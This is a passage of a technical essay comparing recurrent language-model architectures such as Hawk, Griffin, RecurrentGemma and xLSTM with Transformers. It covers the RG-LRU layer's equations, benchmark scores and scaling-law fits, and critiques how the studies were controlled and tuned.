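De and colleagues trained Hawk, Griffin and a Transformer of similar size on the same data, a comparison that the newer RWKV models lack. Hawk and Griffin both use a new recurrent layer, the RG-LRU (real-gated linear recurrent unit). Hawk has no attention, while Griffin adds local attention. After 300 billion training tokens, Griffin scored higher than the Transformer on all six benchmarks at every size they compared. At the largest size, Hawk roughly tied with the Transformer on five of the six but fell behind on MMLU. Google then released RecurrentGemma, a public version of Griffin trained on 2 trillion tokens. Its average score came within a point of those of Google's Gemma Transformers.

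### The RG-LRU layer

An RG-LRU layer stores one number per channel. For each input $x_t$ it computes two gates, a decay and a new state:

$$r_t = \sigma(W_a x_t + b_a) \qquad \text{(recurrence gate)}$$

$$i_t = \sigma(W_x x_t + b_x) \qquad \text{(input gate)}$$

$$a_t = a^{\,c\,r_t} \qquad \text{(decay)}$$

$$h_t = a_t \odot h_{t-1} + (i_t \odot x_t) \odot \sqrt{1-a_t^2} \qquad \text{(state update)}$$

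Training sets the matrices $W_a$ and $W_x$, the vectors $b_a$ and $b_x$, and the vector $a$, whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The constant $c$ is 8. The state $h_t$ is also the layer's output. Unlike Eagle and Gated DeltaNet, the RG-LRU has no keys or queries, so a later token can't retrieve what the layer stored under a particular key. In this respect it resembles the running totals of RWKV-4.

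The input gate scales the new input, and the recurrence gate controls how much the token changes the state. When the recurrence gate is 0, the decay factor is 1 and the square root is 0, so the state doesn't change. When the gate is 1, the channel's decay factor falls to its minimum, $a^8$. De and colleagues started training with $a^8$ between 0.9 and 0.999, so the channel initially keeps at least 90% of its old value even when the gate is 1. Mamba's gate, by contrast, can erase the state and start again from the current token. The square root makes the squares of the two weights add up to one, which keeps the state at a similar size however long the text is.

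Take one channel with $a^8 = 0.9$ and an empty state. The first token brings an input of 5, an input gate of 0.8 and a recurrence gate of 0.5:

$$a_1 = 0.9^{0.5} \approx 0.949, \qquad h_1 \approx 0.949 \times 0 + 0.316 \times (0.8 \times 5) \approx 1.265$$

The second token is filler. Its input is 2, its input gate is 0.5 and its recurrence gate is only 0.1:

$$a_2 = 0.9^{0.1} \approx 0.990, \qquad h_2 \approx 0.990 \times 1.265 + 0.144 \times (0.5 \times 2) \approx 1.396$$

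The channel has kept 99% of what it held and given the filler a weight of 0.144. With a recurrence gate of 0.9 at the second token, it would have kept 91% and given the filler a weight of 0.416. Over a long text, this difference builds up, so the channel would lose half its content in about 7 tokens if the gate stayed at 1, but in about 66 if it stayed at 0.1. De and colleagues believe the gate's main role is to stop uninformative tokens from displacing older information.

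Like other linear recurrences, the RG-LRU can run in parallel over the sequence, but De and colleagues found it faster on Google's TPU chips to process the tokens in order. The layer does so little arithmetic per number that moving data in and out of memory takes most of the time, and the usual parallel method doesn't reduce the amount of data moved. Their code keeps the state in the chip's fast memory throughout, which made the recurrence almost three times as fast as a standard implementation. With this code, Griffin trained about as fast as the Transformer on sequences of 2,048 tokens and faster on longer ones.

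### Hawk's memory and Griffin's

The RG-LRU is part of a recurrent block that sends its input through two branches. One branch applies a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it, and then the RG-LRU. The other applies a simple nonlinear function. The block multiplies the two results and mixes the channels. The convolution already gives Hawk the kind of access to recent tokens that Allen-Zhu found useful in other recurrent models.

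Hawk alternates recurrent blocks with feed-forward layers, and Griffin replaces every third recurrent block with local attention over 1,024 tokens. Griffin and the Transformer baseline both use multi-query attention, in which all query heads share one set of keys and values, but the baseline's attention covers the whole text.

Hawk's memory is very small. The 7-billion-parameter model has 32 recurrent layers with 5,632 channels each, so its whole recurrent state is 180,224 numbers, plus a small buffer of recent inputs for the convolutions. A single Eagle layer with 4,096 channels stores 262,144 numbers. Each local attention layer in Griffin can hold up to 2 × 1,024 × 128 = 262,144. A Griffin of this size has about 10 such layers and 22 recurrent ones, so its attention windows can hold about 2.6 million numbers, while its recurrent states hold only about 124,000.

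Griffin's recurrent layers clearly help, even though so much of its memory is in attention. De and colleagues trained 400-million-parameter models on sequences of 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, holding the total number of tokens constant, and Transformers with only local attention did much worse than Griffin. Griffin with an attention window of 1,024 tokens also beat the Transformer with global attention at all three lengths, but its lead shrank as the sequences grew. The researchers concluded that still longer sequences would probably need a larger window.

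### Training loss

For their main scaling study, De and colleagues trained Hawk, Griffin and the Transformer at sizes from 100 million to 7 billion parameters, plus a 14-billion-parameter Griffin. They trained all the models on MassiveText, a DeepMind dataset, in sequences of 2,048 tokens. The number of training tokens rose with model size, from 1.9 billion for the smallest models to 132.5 billion at 7 billion parameters. This follows the Chinchilla scaling laws, under which roughly 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of computation.

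Griffin had a lower validation loss than the Transformer at every training budget. Hawk's loss was slightly higher than the Transformer's, but the gap appeared to close as the budget increased. The researchers plotted loss against training computation, so the recurrent models' slightly larger parameter counts don't give them an unfair advantage.

The result is good evidence for Griffin on short texts. In a sequence of 2,048 tokens, Griffin's 1,024-token attention window covers the full preceding context for half of all predictions. For Hawk, the trend is based on one run at each size. The researchers tuned the learning rate and other settings on small models and extrapolated them to the large ones, so a poor extrapolation for either architecture could have changed the apparent gap at the largest sizes.

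A later comparison at Google also found that Hawk's gap with the Transformer narrowed as the models grew, though mostly between the two smallest sizes. In *MesaNet*, von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues (2025) trained Hawk, a Transformer and several other recurrent models on the same 50 billion tokens in the same order, and tuned the learning rate separately for each. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss, on six collections of text. Hawk's average was 19% higher (worse) than the Transformer's at 145 million parameters, 5.5% higher at 400 million and 4.6% higher at 1 billion.

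Hawk and the Transformer had almost equal average losses, but how they compared depended heavily on the length of the text. With 1 billion parameters, Hawk had a slightly lower perplexity than the Transformer on LAMBADA, whose passages average 78 tokens, but a 16% higher one on Qasper, a collection of research papers. Von Oswald and colleagues then compared the models' losses at each position in the text. Hawk had the lowest loss of all the models they tested, including the Transformer, over the first 64 tokens. After that its advantage dropped sharply, and it fell behind most of the others.

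In tests on books, Hawk's and Griffin's predictions kept improving with more context on sequences at least four times as long as those in training. The Transformer baselines couldn't match this. Training on sequences of 8,192 tokens further improved predictions on long texts but made them slightly worse on short ones.

### Hawk's benchmark scores

De and colleagues trained a separate set of models for benchmarks, each on 300 billion tokens. The table shows each recurrent model's score minus the Transformer's, in percentage points. The Transformer in the 7B columns has 6 billion parameters.

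| Test | Hawk 1B | Hawk 3B | Hawk 7B | Griffin 1B | Griffin 3B | Griffin 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | +0.8 | −0.4 | −3.9 | +0.6 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| HellaSwag | −1.5 | +0.7 | +0.6 | +2.4 | +2.5 | +1.6 |
| PIQA | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +2.4 | +0.5 | +1.5 |
| WinoGrande | −4.8 | +0.4 | −0.5 | +3.2 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| ARC-Easy | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.3 | +6.8 | +3.4 | +1.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.8 | +1.0 | +0.7 | +1.5 | +2.2 | +2.7 |
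| Average | −0.8 | +0.5 | −0.4 | +2.8 | +1.7 | +1.6 |

Apart from a poor WinoGrande score at the smallest size, Hawk stays close to the Transformer on every benchmark except MMLU. On MMLU, Hawk scored 29.7 against the Transformer's 28.9 at 1 billion parameters, and 31.3 against 31.7 at 3 billion. At the largest size Hawk scored 35.0, while the Transformer scored 38.9 with about a billion fewer parameters. The near-ties at the smaller sizes are not very informative, because guessing would score 25. Hawk's deficit appeared only once the Transformer scored well above chance, so small experiments would have missed it.

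Each score comes from a single training run. To measure how much scores vary by chance, Madaan, Singh and colleagues trained ten Transformers with 7 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, changing only the random starting weights (*Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, 2024). The standard deviation between runs was 0.57 points on MMLU, 0.21 on HellaSwag, 0.41 on PIQA and 0.80 on ARC-Challenge. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times as large. Hawk's small leads on PIQA and ARC-Challenge are within this variation, but its MMLU deficit is nearly five times the standard deviation for such a difference.

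The noise on MMLU may be larger for Hawk than this estimate, because Madaan and colleagues' models still scored near chance on the test. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026), which studied much smaller models, found that benchmarks look steadier than they are when scores are near chance. But it would take a lot of extra noise to explain 3.9 points.

MMLU scores also depend on the form of the question. Madaan and colleagues' models averaged 25.9% when they had to pick the letter of the right answer, but 37.5% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the full answers. The score of a larger model they trained jumped on the letter version at around 800 billion tokens, so a low score at 300 billion tokens could mean that a model hasn't yet learned to answer with letters. That probably doesn't explain Hawk's score, because De and colleagues seem to have scored the full answers.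 They adjusted the MMLU scores for the number of characters in each answer, which would have no purpose for single letters.

The best clue to the cause of Hawk's deficit is Griffin, which adds local attention to the same recurrent layer and was trained on the same data. With 7 billion parameters, Griffin scored 39.3, slightly above the Transformer. Adding local attention was enough to remove the deficit, at least in this one pair of runs.

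### How much context the benchmarks need

Hawk's ties on the other tests are less impressive because several of those tests require little memory. Von Oswald and colleagues trained Transformers whose attention covered only the latest 4, 16, 64, 256 or 1,024 tokens and checked which scores improved with a larger window. Scores on PIQA, WinoGrande and both ARC tests hardly improved, while those on HellaSwag, LAMBADA and the reading-comprehension test RACE did. At 400 million parameters, a model limited to 4 tokens per attention layer scored 67.9 on PIQA and 44.5 on ARC-Easy, compared with 69.9 and 46.0 for the full Transformer. Information can travel further than 4 tokens through a stack of such layers, but the model is still very restricted.

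The researchers then averaged the two groups of tests separately. With 1 billion parameters, Hawk scored 51.6 on the tests that need little context, the same as the Transformer. On the tests that need more context, Hawk scored 41.2 and the Transformer scored 45.5.

Four of the six tests in the Griffin paper belong to the group that needs little context, which helps explain why Hawk could match the Transformer on them even though it became less accurate on longer lists in a phone-book lookup task. This grouping may not hold for larger models, because the small models scored close to chance on WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, and a stronger model might use the context better.

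### Griffin against its Transformer and Llama-2

Griffin's lead over its Transformer baseline looks more solid than any of Hawk's. Griffin scores higher in all 18 comparisons, and at the largest size it leads by 1.6 points on HellaSwag, more than five times the expected variation between two runs. However, its average lead shrank from 2.8 points at 1 billion parameters to 1.6 at the largest size, where Griffin also had more parameters than the Transformer. The results don't show whether Griffin would still lead at larger sizes.

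Griffin nearly ties Llama-2 on average but scores clearly lower on MMLU. With 7 billion parameters, Griffin scored 39.3 on MMLU, against 45.3 for Llama-2, but offset this with leads of up to 3.4 points on the other tests. The 14-billion-parameter Griffin averaged 69.5, against 69.3 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2, but scored 49.5 on MMLU, against 54.8.

Griffin's architecture probably didn't cause these MMLU deficits, because the Transformer baseline did no better. It scored 38.9, which is 6.4 points below Llama-2. Llama-2 was trained for much longer, so it had far more opportunity to learn the facts that MMLU tests. Differences in data may also have contributed. Most of the benefit of the extra training is hidden in an average over six tests, because five of them test common sense or school science.

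With 3 billion parameters, Hawk averaged 59.5 and Mamba 58.5, even though Hawk was trained on half as many tokens. But the Transformer baseline also beat Mamba, with 59.0, so much of Hawk's advantage probably comes from the data or the training settings.

### RecurrentGemma against Gemma

In *RecurrentGemma*, Botev, De, Smith and colleagues (2024) took the Griffin design well past 300 billion tokens, training two models on 2 trillion tokens each from the same data as the Gemma Transformers. They doubled the attention window to 2,048 tokens and trained on sequences of 8,192, so the window covered a quarter of the longest context instead of half. The larger model, RecurrentGemma-9B, has 8.6 billion parameters. Gemma-7B is almost exactly the same size, but the "7B" in its name leaves out the large table of vectors that represents the vocabulary.

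The models did not see the same amount of text. Gemma-2B trained on 3 trillion tokens and Gemma-7B on 6 trillion.

| Test | What it covers | Gemma 2B | Recurrent-Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Recurrent-Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | | 3 trillion | 2 trillion | 6 trillion | 2 trillion |
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 42.3 | 38.4 | 64.3 | 60.5 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 53.2 | 52.5 | 63.4 | 70.5 |
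| Natural Questions | Factual questions | 12.5 | 11.5 | 23.0 | 21.7 |
| HellaSwag | Likely continuations | 71.4 | 71.0 | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| PIQA | Physical common sense | 77.3 | 78.5 | 81.2 | 81.3 |
| SIQA | Social common sense | 49.7 | 51.8 | 51.8 | 52.3 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 65.3 | 63.7 | 71.3 | 73.2 |
| WinoGrande | Resolving references | 65.4 | 67.8 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no reading questions | 69.4 | 71.3 | 83.2 | 80.3 |
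| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 47.8 | 47.2 | 52.8 | 51.8 |
| ARC-Easy | School science | 73.2 | 72.9 | 81.5 | 78.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | Harder school science | 42.1 | 42.3 | 53.2 | 52.0 |
| GSM8K | Mathematics word problems | 17.7 | 13.4 | 46.4 | 42.6 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 11.8 | 11.0 | 24.3 | 23.8 |
| HumanEval | Python functions | 22.0 | 21.3 | 32.3 | 31.1 |
| MBPP | Short Python programs | 29.2 | 28.8 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
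| AGIEval | Human exams | 24.2 | 23.8 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | Mixed reasoning | 35.2 | 35.3 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| Average | | 45.0 | 44.6 | 56.9 | 56.1 |

Gemma is ahead on 12 of the 18 tests at each size, mostly by small margins. The larger pair's average depends heavily on TriviaQA, where RecurrentGemma-9B leads by 7.1 points. Without that test, RecurrentGemma-9B's average deficit would grow from 0.8 points to about 1.2. The TriviaQA lead is hard to explain, since the model trails on Natural Questions, which also tests factual knowledge, and leads by no more than 1.9 points on any other test.

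At both sizes, RecurrentGemma trails Gemma most on MMLU and GSM8K, by around 4 points each. Its shorter training is a plausible cause, because Griffin had no MMLU deficit when De and colleagues trained it on the same tokens as a Transformer. But the deficits are about the same at both sizes. If shorter training were the only cause, they would probably be larger for RecurrentGemma-9B, whose Gemma counterpart was trained on three times as many tokens, than for the 2B model, whose counterpart was trained on only 50% more. Scores for a Gemma model after 2 trillion tokens would help to test this explanation, but Botev and colleagues compare only the finished models.

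A Gemma model trained on three times the tokens has not necessarily had three times the useful training. Both families finished on a smaller, higher-quality dataset, and that stage can have a disproportionate effect. Zuo, Velikanov and colleagues (2024) reported in *Falcon Mamba* that the last stage of training their attention-free model used about 10% of its tokens and raised its GSM8K score from 21.8 to 52.5.

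RecurrentGemma-9B trailed Gemma-7B by somewhat more in independent tests. Zuo and colleagues report scores from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. On six harder tests, RecurrentGemma-9B averaged 13.2 and Gemma-7B averaged 15.3, on a scale where guessing earns about zero. RecurrentGemma was 4.2 points ahead at following instructions. It was behind on the other five tests, including by 3.8 points on a harder version of MMLU, 4.4 on reasoning about long stories and 6.3 on BIG-Bench Hard, where Google's own test had shown a tie.

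These results show that Griffin's design still works when trained on 2 trillion tokens and produces a model that performs close to a good Transformer. They can't show that Griffin needs less data than a Transformer, because nobody has published a matched Transformer for that run.

RecurrentGemma scores slightly lower than Gemma but generates text much faster. On a single chip, Botev and colleagues measured the 9B model producing up to about a hundred times as much text per second as Gemma-7B. They attribute the size of that gap mainly to Gemma-7B's full multi-head attention, which requires an unusually large KV cache. The two architectures process prompts at similar speeds.

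### What Google has published since

RecurrentGemma-9B is still the largest model in the series, and Google's main open models have remained Transformers. Google's *Model Page* for Gemma 2 lists an MMLU score of 71.3 for the 9-billion-parameter version, nearly 11 points above RecurrentGemma-9B. Gemma 2 9B also scores 7 points above the original Gemma-7B, which is a Transformer too, so most of the 11-point gap must come from something other than the choice between attention and recurrence.

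Gemma 4, the current family, uses local attention, as Griffin does. According to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*, 50 of the 31-billion-parameter model's 60 layers use local attention with a window of 1,024 tokens, the same as Griffin's default. The other 10 use global attention, and none of the 60 are recurrent.

Google's researchers have continued to work on recurrent memory in smaller models, and one line of work began with Titans. *Titans Revisited* (2025) describes it as local attention combined with a neural memory that keeps learning as the model reads and changes more when the text is surprising. *Nested Learning* (2025) extended this with a memory that also learns how to update itself. *Memory Caching* (2026) tested recurrent models whose memory can grow, including some with 760 million parameters trained on 30 billion tokens. Von Oswald and colleagues warn that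 the original Titans comparison used one learning rate for every architecture, which probably biased the results.

*MesaNet* also uses the RG-LRU. Because Hawk was strong at the beginning of a text, von Oswald and colleagues alternated its layers with Mesa layers. A Mesa layer's matrix memory gives the best linear fit to all the keys and values so far, with older ones counting less. At 1 billion parameters, this attention-free combination had a slightly lower average perplexity than the Transformer. On tests of recall from the prompt, it scored 40.0, compared with 52.3 for the Transformer.

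## Does training loss keep pace as models grow?

In experiments with up to 7 billion parameters, attention-free models with a linear recurrence have kept pace with Transformers on loss. Older recurrent networks fell further behind as training budgets grew. Some researchers project that recurrent models will need fewer training tokens than Transformers at larger sizes, but the margins of error are wider than the predicted differences.

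### What a scaling law measures

The most widely used scaling law, from DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022, predicts a model's loss by adding three terms:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. Researchers train models of several sizes on several amounts of text, then choose the other five numbers so that the formula matches the losses they observe. $E$ is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. If $\beta$ is 0.22, for example, doubling the tokens cuts the third term by 14%.

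Whether one architecture keeps pace with another depends on which of these numbers differ. If a recurrent model has a larger $B$ than a Transformer and the other numbers are equal, it needs a fixed multiple of the Transformer's tokens to reach the same loss, at every model size. If it has a smaller $\beta$ instead, the multiple grows as training gets longer, so a small gap in a short experiment can become very large in a long training run. If it has a higher $E$, it can never reach some losses that the Transformer can.

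### LSTMs fell further behind

The LSTM (long short-term memory network) dates from 1997 and was the leading recurrent architecture for language before the Transformer. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers on sequences of 1,024 tokens and compared their losses at each position. The LSTMs did as well as the Transformers on tokens near the start but fell behind on later ones, evidently because they made poor use of longer context.

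Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how the gap changes with the amount of computation, $C$. They trained Transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. They then fitted a curve to the best losses at each training budget, assuming an irreducible loss of 1.9 for both:

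$$L_{\text{Transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093}, \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. The ratio grows because loss falls as a power of computation, with an exponent of 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. At equal loss, the Transformer's computation therefore rises as the 0.72 power of the LSTM's (0.067 / 0.093), so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation multiplies the Transformer's advantage by about 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate an advantage of about 77 times at 2017 training budgets.

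Such a difference in exponents seems unusual. Removing four refinements that Transformers have gained since 2017 changed the exponent only from 0.093 to 0.089. Those refinements reduce the compute needed for training by about the same factor at every scale.

The LSTM figures come from very small models with only one layer, although a two-layer version did worse. A loss of 5.3 means the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 0.5%. The sequences were 128 tokens long, and training passed error signals back through only 32 tokens at a time, so the LSTMs had little chance to learn to retain information for longer. Gundlach and colleagues found few published guidelines for scaling LSTMs and accept that better settings might narrow the gap.

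Small errors in an exponent also have large effects on an extrapolation. The researchers estimated that training became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the estimate ranged from 485 to 35,860 times.

### Why linear recurrences can do better

Linear recurrent models avoid several of the LSTM's limitations. An LSTM's nonlinear update prevents parallel training and tends to make error signals fade or blow up as they pass back through the text. With a linear update, error signals can reach back across thousands of tokens.

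Many of the newer models also have a much larger memory. An LSTM layer stores two numbers per channel, while a layer with matrix memories and heads of 64 channels stores 64. Memory size can't be the whole explanation, because Hawk's recurrent layers store only one number per channel, yet its loss seemed to catch up with the Transformer's on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Hawk and the other linear models take the rest of their design from the Transformer, including its deep stack of feed-forward layers. These shared parts may explain much of the Transformer's improvement with size.

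Merrill and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to expect equal exponents. They treat language modelling as a huge number of separate tasks, a few common and most rare. A model learns the common tasks first, and each later task lowers the loss a little less than the one before. In this theory, the exponents depend only on how quickly the tasks become rarer, which is a property of the text. The architecture determines how many parameters and examples each task requires, so it changes $A$ and $B$. If an architecture can't learn some tasks fully, $E$ rises too.

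The theory is a simplification, and two results fit it poorly. LSTMs and Transformers appeared to have different exponents, although a higher $E$ can look like a smaller exponent over a limited range of scale. Merrill and colleagues also tested a version of Gated DeltaNet that can't reverse the sign of what it has stored under a key. This version should be able to express fewer tasks, but its loss improved with scale about as well as the full version's.

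### xLSTM up to 7 billion parameters

The largest study of loss in attention-free models examines xLSTM, a modern successor to the LSTM. Its layers store a matrix for each head. One gate sets the decay and another sets the write strength.

In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 380 xLSTM models and 292 Transformers, with 80 million to 7 billion parameters, on 2 billion to 2 trillion tokens. The Transformers used the Llama-2 design with full multi-head attention. Both architectures trained on the same filtered web text, normally in sequences of 8,192 tokens. In one set of runs, the researchers trained models of chosen sizes on increasing numbers of tokens. In the other, they fixed the total computation and varied its split between model size and amount of text.

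xLSTM had a lower validation loss than the Transformer at equal computation across almost five orders of magnitude. How the researchers counted computation matters here, because they included the part of attention's cost that the $6ND$ rule leaves out. By the formula of Kaplan and colleagues, this part adds a fraction $n/12d$ to the computation, where $n$ is the sequence length and $d$ is the number of channels. At 8,192 tokens, it adds about 67% for a model with 1,024 channels and 17% for one with 4,096.

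This extra computation explains most of xLSTM's advantage. For each fixed compute budget, Beck and colleagues found the model size that gave the lowest loss. The best xLSTM was larger than the best Transformer, and the two had trained on similar numbers of tokens. At a given model size, the best models of both architectures had about the same loss, but xLSTM's layers needed less computation, which allowed a larger model for the same budget. The budgets in this part of the study went up to 6 × 10²⁰ operations, far less than the largest runs used.

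The saving therefore depends on the length of the training sequences. Beck and colleagues repeated the fixed-budget experiments with sequences of 2,048 and 16,384 tokens. xLSTM was the better choice at all three lengths, and its advantage grew with length. The formula implies that, at a fixed length, the saving shrinks as models get wider, because attention takes up a smaller share of the total.

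The fitted exponents are consistent with xLSTM's lead over the Transformer shrinking slowly. Beck and colleagues grouped the models by the number of training tokens per parameter and fitted a simple power law to each group. In all five groups that allow a comparison, the Transformer's exponent was slightly larger, at 0.047 to 0.050 compared with 0.046 or 0.047 for xLSTM. A difference of 0.002 would lower the Transformer's loss by about 1.4% relative to xLSTM's over a thousandfold increase in computation. This is much smaller than the difference between LSTMs and Transformers, and it may be noise.

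Three of the five authors, including Sepp Hochreiter, one of the LSTM's inventors, work at NXAI, the company behind xLSTM. Beck and colleagues also trained both architectures with a recipe from an earlier xLSTM model, which may have favored xLSTM. The best Transformer size grew with computation to the power 0.575, close to the 0.571 found in an independent study of Transformers. A badly broken baseline is therefore unlikely, though better tuning might still have lowered the Transformers' loss a little. Beck and colleagues measured only loss and speed, not benchmark performance or recall.

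### Three more attention-free designs

An earlier study reached a similar result with different recurrent models. In *Scaling Laws for Linear Complexity Language Models*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) compared a LLaMA-based Transformer with TNL, HGRN2 and cosFormer2. TNL's decay is fixed after training, HGRN2's depends on the text, and cosFormer2 has none. They trained each model at six sizes from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens of English and Chinese.

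The table compares the Transformer with HGRN2, which had the lowest perplexity of the recurrent models in most of the tests.

| Parameters | WikiText-2: Transformer | WikiText-2: HGRN2 | LAMBADA: Transformer | LAMBADA: HGRN2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 82.7 | 73.0 | 291.3 | 270.1 |
| 160 million | 51.1 | 43.8 | 69.9 | 52.8 |
| 410 million | 29.8 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 19.3 |
| 1 billion | 26.5 | 21.0 | 12.8 | 10.9 |
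| 3 billion | 23.0 | 15.6 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| 7 billion | 15.2 | 13.8 | 5.9 | 5.2 |

HGRN2 does better than the Transformer at every size on both texts, but the Transformer's results on WikiText-2 look unreliable. Its perplexity hardly improves between 410 million and 3 billion parameters, then drops by a third. Shen and colleagues also tried Transformers of different shapes at 1 billion parameters. Widening the model from 1,536 to 1,792 channels, with fewer layers to keep the size constant, lowered its perplexity from 26.2 to 19.8, below HGRN2's 21.0. This cut the loss by about 9%, whereas Kaplan and colleagues found that shape normally changes it by only a few percent.

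Tuning may be part of the problem. Shen and colleagues used the same learning rate for every architecture and size, but a rate that works well for one model can work poorly for another.

The LAMBADA results are smoother. When perplexity is converted to loss, HGRN2's lead falls from 0.28 at 160 million parameters to 0.13 at 7 billion. The curves that Shen and colleagues fitted to training loss also favor the Transformer as scale increases, with an exponent of 0.080 compared with 0.075 to 0.077 for the recurrent models. At those rates, the Transformer's loss would fall by about 1% or less relative to theirs with each tenfold increase in computation.

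Shen and colleagues conclude that linear models scale about as well as Transformers, and the losses they report support this up to 7 billion parameters. The same linear models were clearly worse than Transformers at retrieving information from long texts. This weakness may not show in the average loss, because few tokens depend on exact recall.

### The Olmo Hybrid fits

Merrill and colleagues ran a more tightly controlled comparison, though with smaller models. They trained a Transformer, a pure Gated DeltaNet model and a hybrid with the same mix of layers as Olmo Hybrid. They trained each at seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, with the same data and optimizer settings. At five points in each run, between 10 and 160 tokens per parameter, they lowered the learning rate to zero and recorded the loss. This gave 35 measurements for each architecture, each averaged over 11 collections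 of text.

Fitting all five numbers in the scaling law separately for each architecture gave these values:

| Architecture | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.65 | 108.83 | 0.252 | 83.45 | 0.213 |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 1.46 | 36.24 | 0.183 | 102.72 | 0.227 |
| Hybrid | 1.60 | 71.14 | 0.226 | 81.72 | 0.219 |

Pure Gated DeltaNet has a smaller $\alpha$ than the Transformer, which suggests that recurrent models may fall behind as they grow. Ten times as many parameters would cut the Transformer's size term by 44% but Gated DeltaNet's by only 34%. Gated DeltaNet's $\beta$ is slightly larger, so it would benefit a little more from extra training text.

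Taken alone, the exponents are misleading. For a Transformer with 7 billion parameters and 5.93 trillion training tokens, about the scale of Olmo 3, the formula gives

$$1.65 + \frac{108.83}{(7 \times 10^{9})^{0.252}} + \frac{83.45}{(5.93 \times 10^{12})^{0.213}} \approx 1.65 + 0.36 + 0.16 = 2.17$$

Olmo 3's actual loss was also 2.17. For pure Gated DeltaNet at the same scale, the formula gives

$$1.46 + \frac{36.24}{(7 \times 10^{9})^{0.183}} + \frac{102.72}{(5.93 \times 10^{12})^{0.227}} \approx 1.46 + 0.57 + 0.13 = 2.16$$

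The two totals are nearly the same, even though their terms differ. Gated DeltaNet's size term is larger by 0.21, but its irreducible loss is smaller by 0.19. With only seven model sizes, the fit can't reliably distinguish a low $E$ with a slowly shrinking size term from a higher $E$ with a quickly shrinking one. The 95% interval for $\alpha$ runs from 0.14 to 0.34 for the Transformer and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Gated DeltaNet. When Merrill and colleagues set all the exponents to 0.22, the Transformer instead had the lower irreducible loss, at 1.55 compared with 1.61 for Gated DeltaNet.

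xLSTM's irreducible loss is just as hard to pin down. Beck and colleagues' estimate moved from 1.07 to 1.20 when they changed one setting of the fitting procedure.

### Projected savings in training tokens

Merrill and colleagues used the fits to project how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their small experiments. A saving of 2 means a model needs half as many tokens as a Transformer of the same size.

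| Parameters | Tokens for the Transformer | Pure Gated DeltaNet: saving (95% interval) | Hybrid: saving (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 776.5 billion | 0.82 (0.45–2.50) | 1.32 (0.67–4.02) |
| 3 billion | 90.0 billion | 1.13 (0.77–1.63) | 1.57 (1.11–2.50) |
| 7 billion | 35.1 billion | 1.30 (0.68–2.30) | 1.68 (0.91–3.47) |
| 13 billion | 21.5 billion | 1.41 (0.65–2.75) | 1.75 (0.84–4.12) |
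| 30 billion | 13.1 billion | 1.56 (0.61–3.44) | 1.82 (0.77–4.98) |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 1.70 (0.57–4.23) | 1.89 (0.71–5.81) |

Pure Gated DeltaNet needs an estimated 22% more tokens than the Transformer at 1 billion parameters but 41% fewer at 70 billion. But its intervals all include a ratio of 1, so the data are compatible with no saving at any size. The hybrid's interval excludes 1 only at 3 billion parameters. These intervals are probably too narrow, because Merrill and colleagues treated the 35 measurements as independent, although each group of five came from a single training run.

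The growth of the savings with model size also has little bearing on how developers train large models. A Transformer with 70 billion parameters would reach the target loss after only 9 billion tokens, or about one token for every eight parameters, while the small experiments all used at least 10 tokens per parameter. Olmo 3 32B, a Transformer of the same design, trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. The bottom rows of the table therefore describe the very start of a large training run.

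The hybrid's best-supported advantage is in $B$. With all exponents set to 0.22, its $B$ is 83.7 and the Transformer's is 94.9, and the 95% intervals don't overlap. If every other term were equal, the hybrid would reach any given loss with fewer tokens by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{94.9}{83.7}\right)^{1/0.22} \approx 1.8$$

In the same fit, however, the hybrid's irreducible loss is higher, at 1.58 compared with 1.55 for the Transformer. For models with 7 billion parameters trained on 6 trillion tokens, this cancels the hybrid's gains in the other terms, and the formula gives a loss of about 2.15 for both. The full-sized Olmo Hybrid finished with a lower loss than Olmo 3, at 2.14 against 2.17, so this version of the fit seems to understate the hybrid's advantage. Because the hybrid includes global attention, its advantage isn't evidence for recurrence alone.

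The small experiments show the trend more directly. Merrill and colleagues also measured the models' loss in bits per byte (lower is better) on text from mathematics, code and question-answering tests. They included pure Mamba-2 models in this comparison.

| Architecture | 60M | 190M | 370M | 760M | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.155 | 0.950 | 0.839 | 0.747 | 0.682 |
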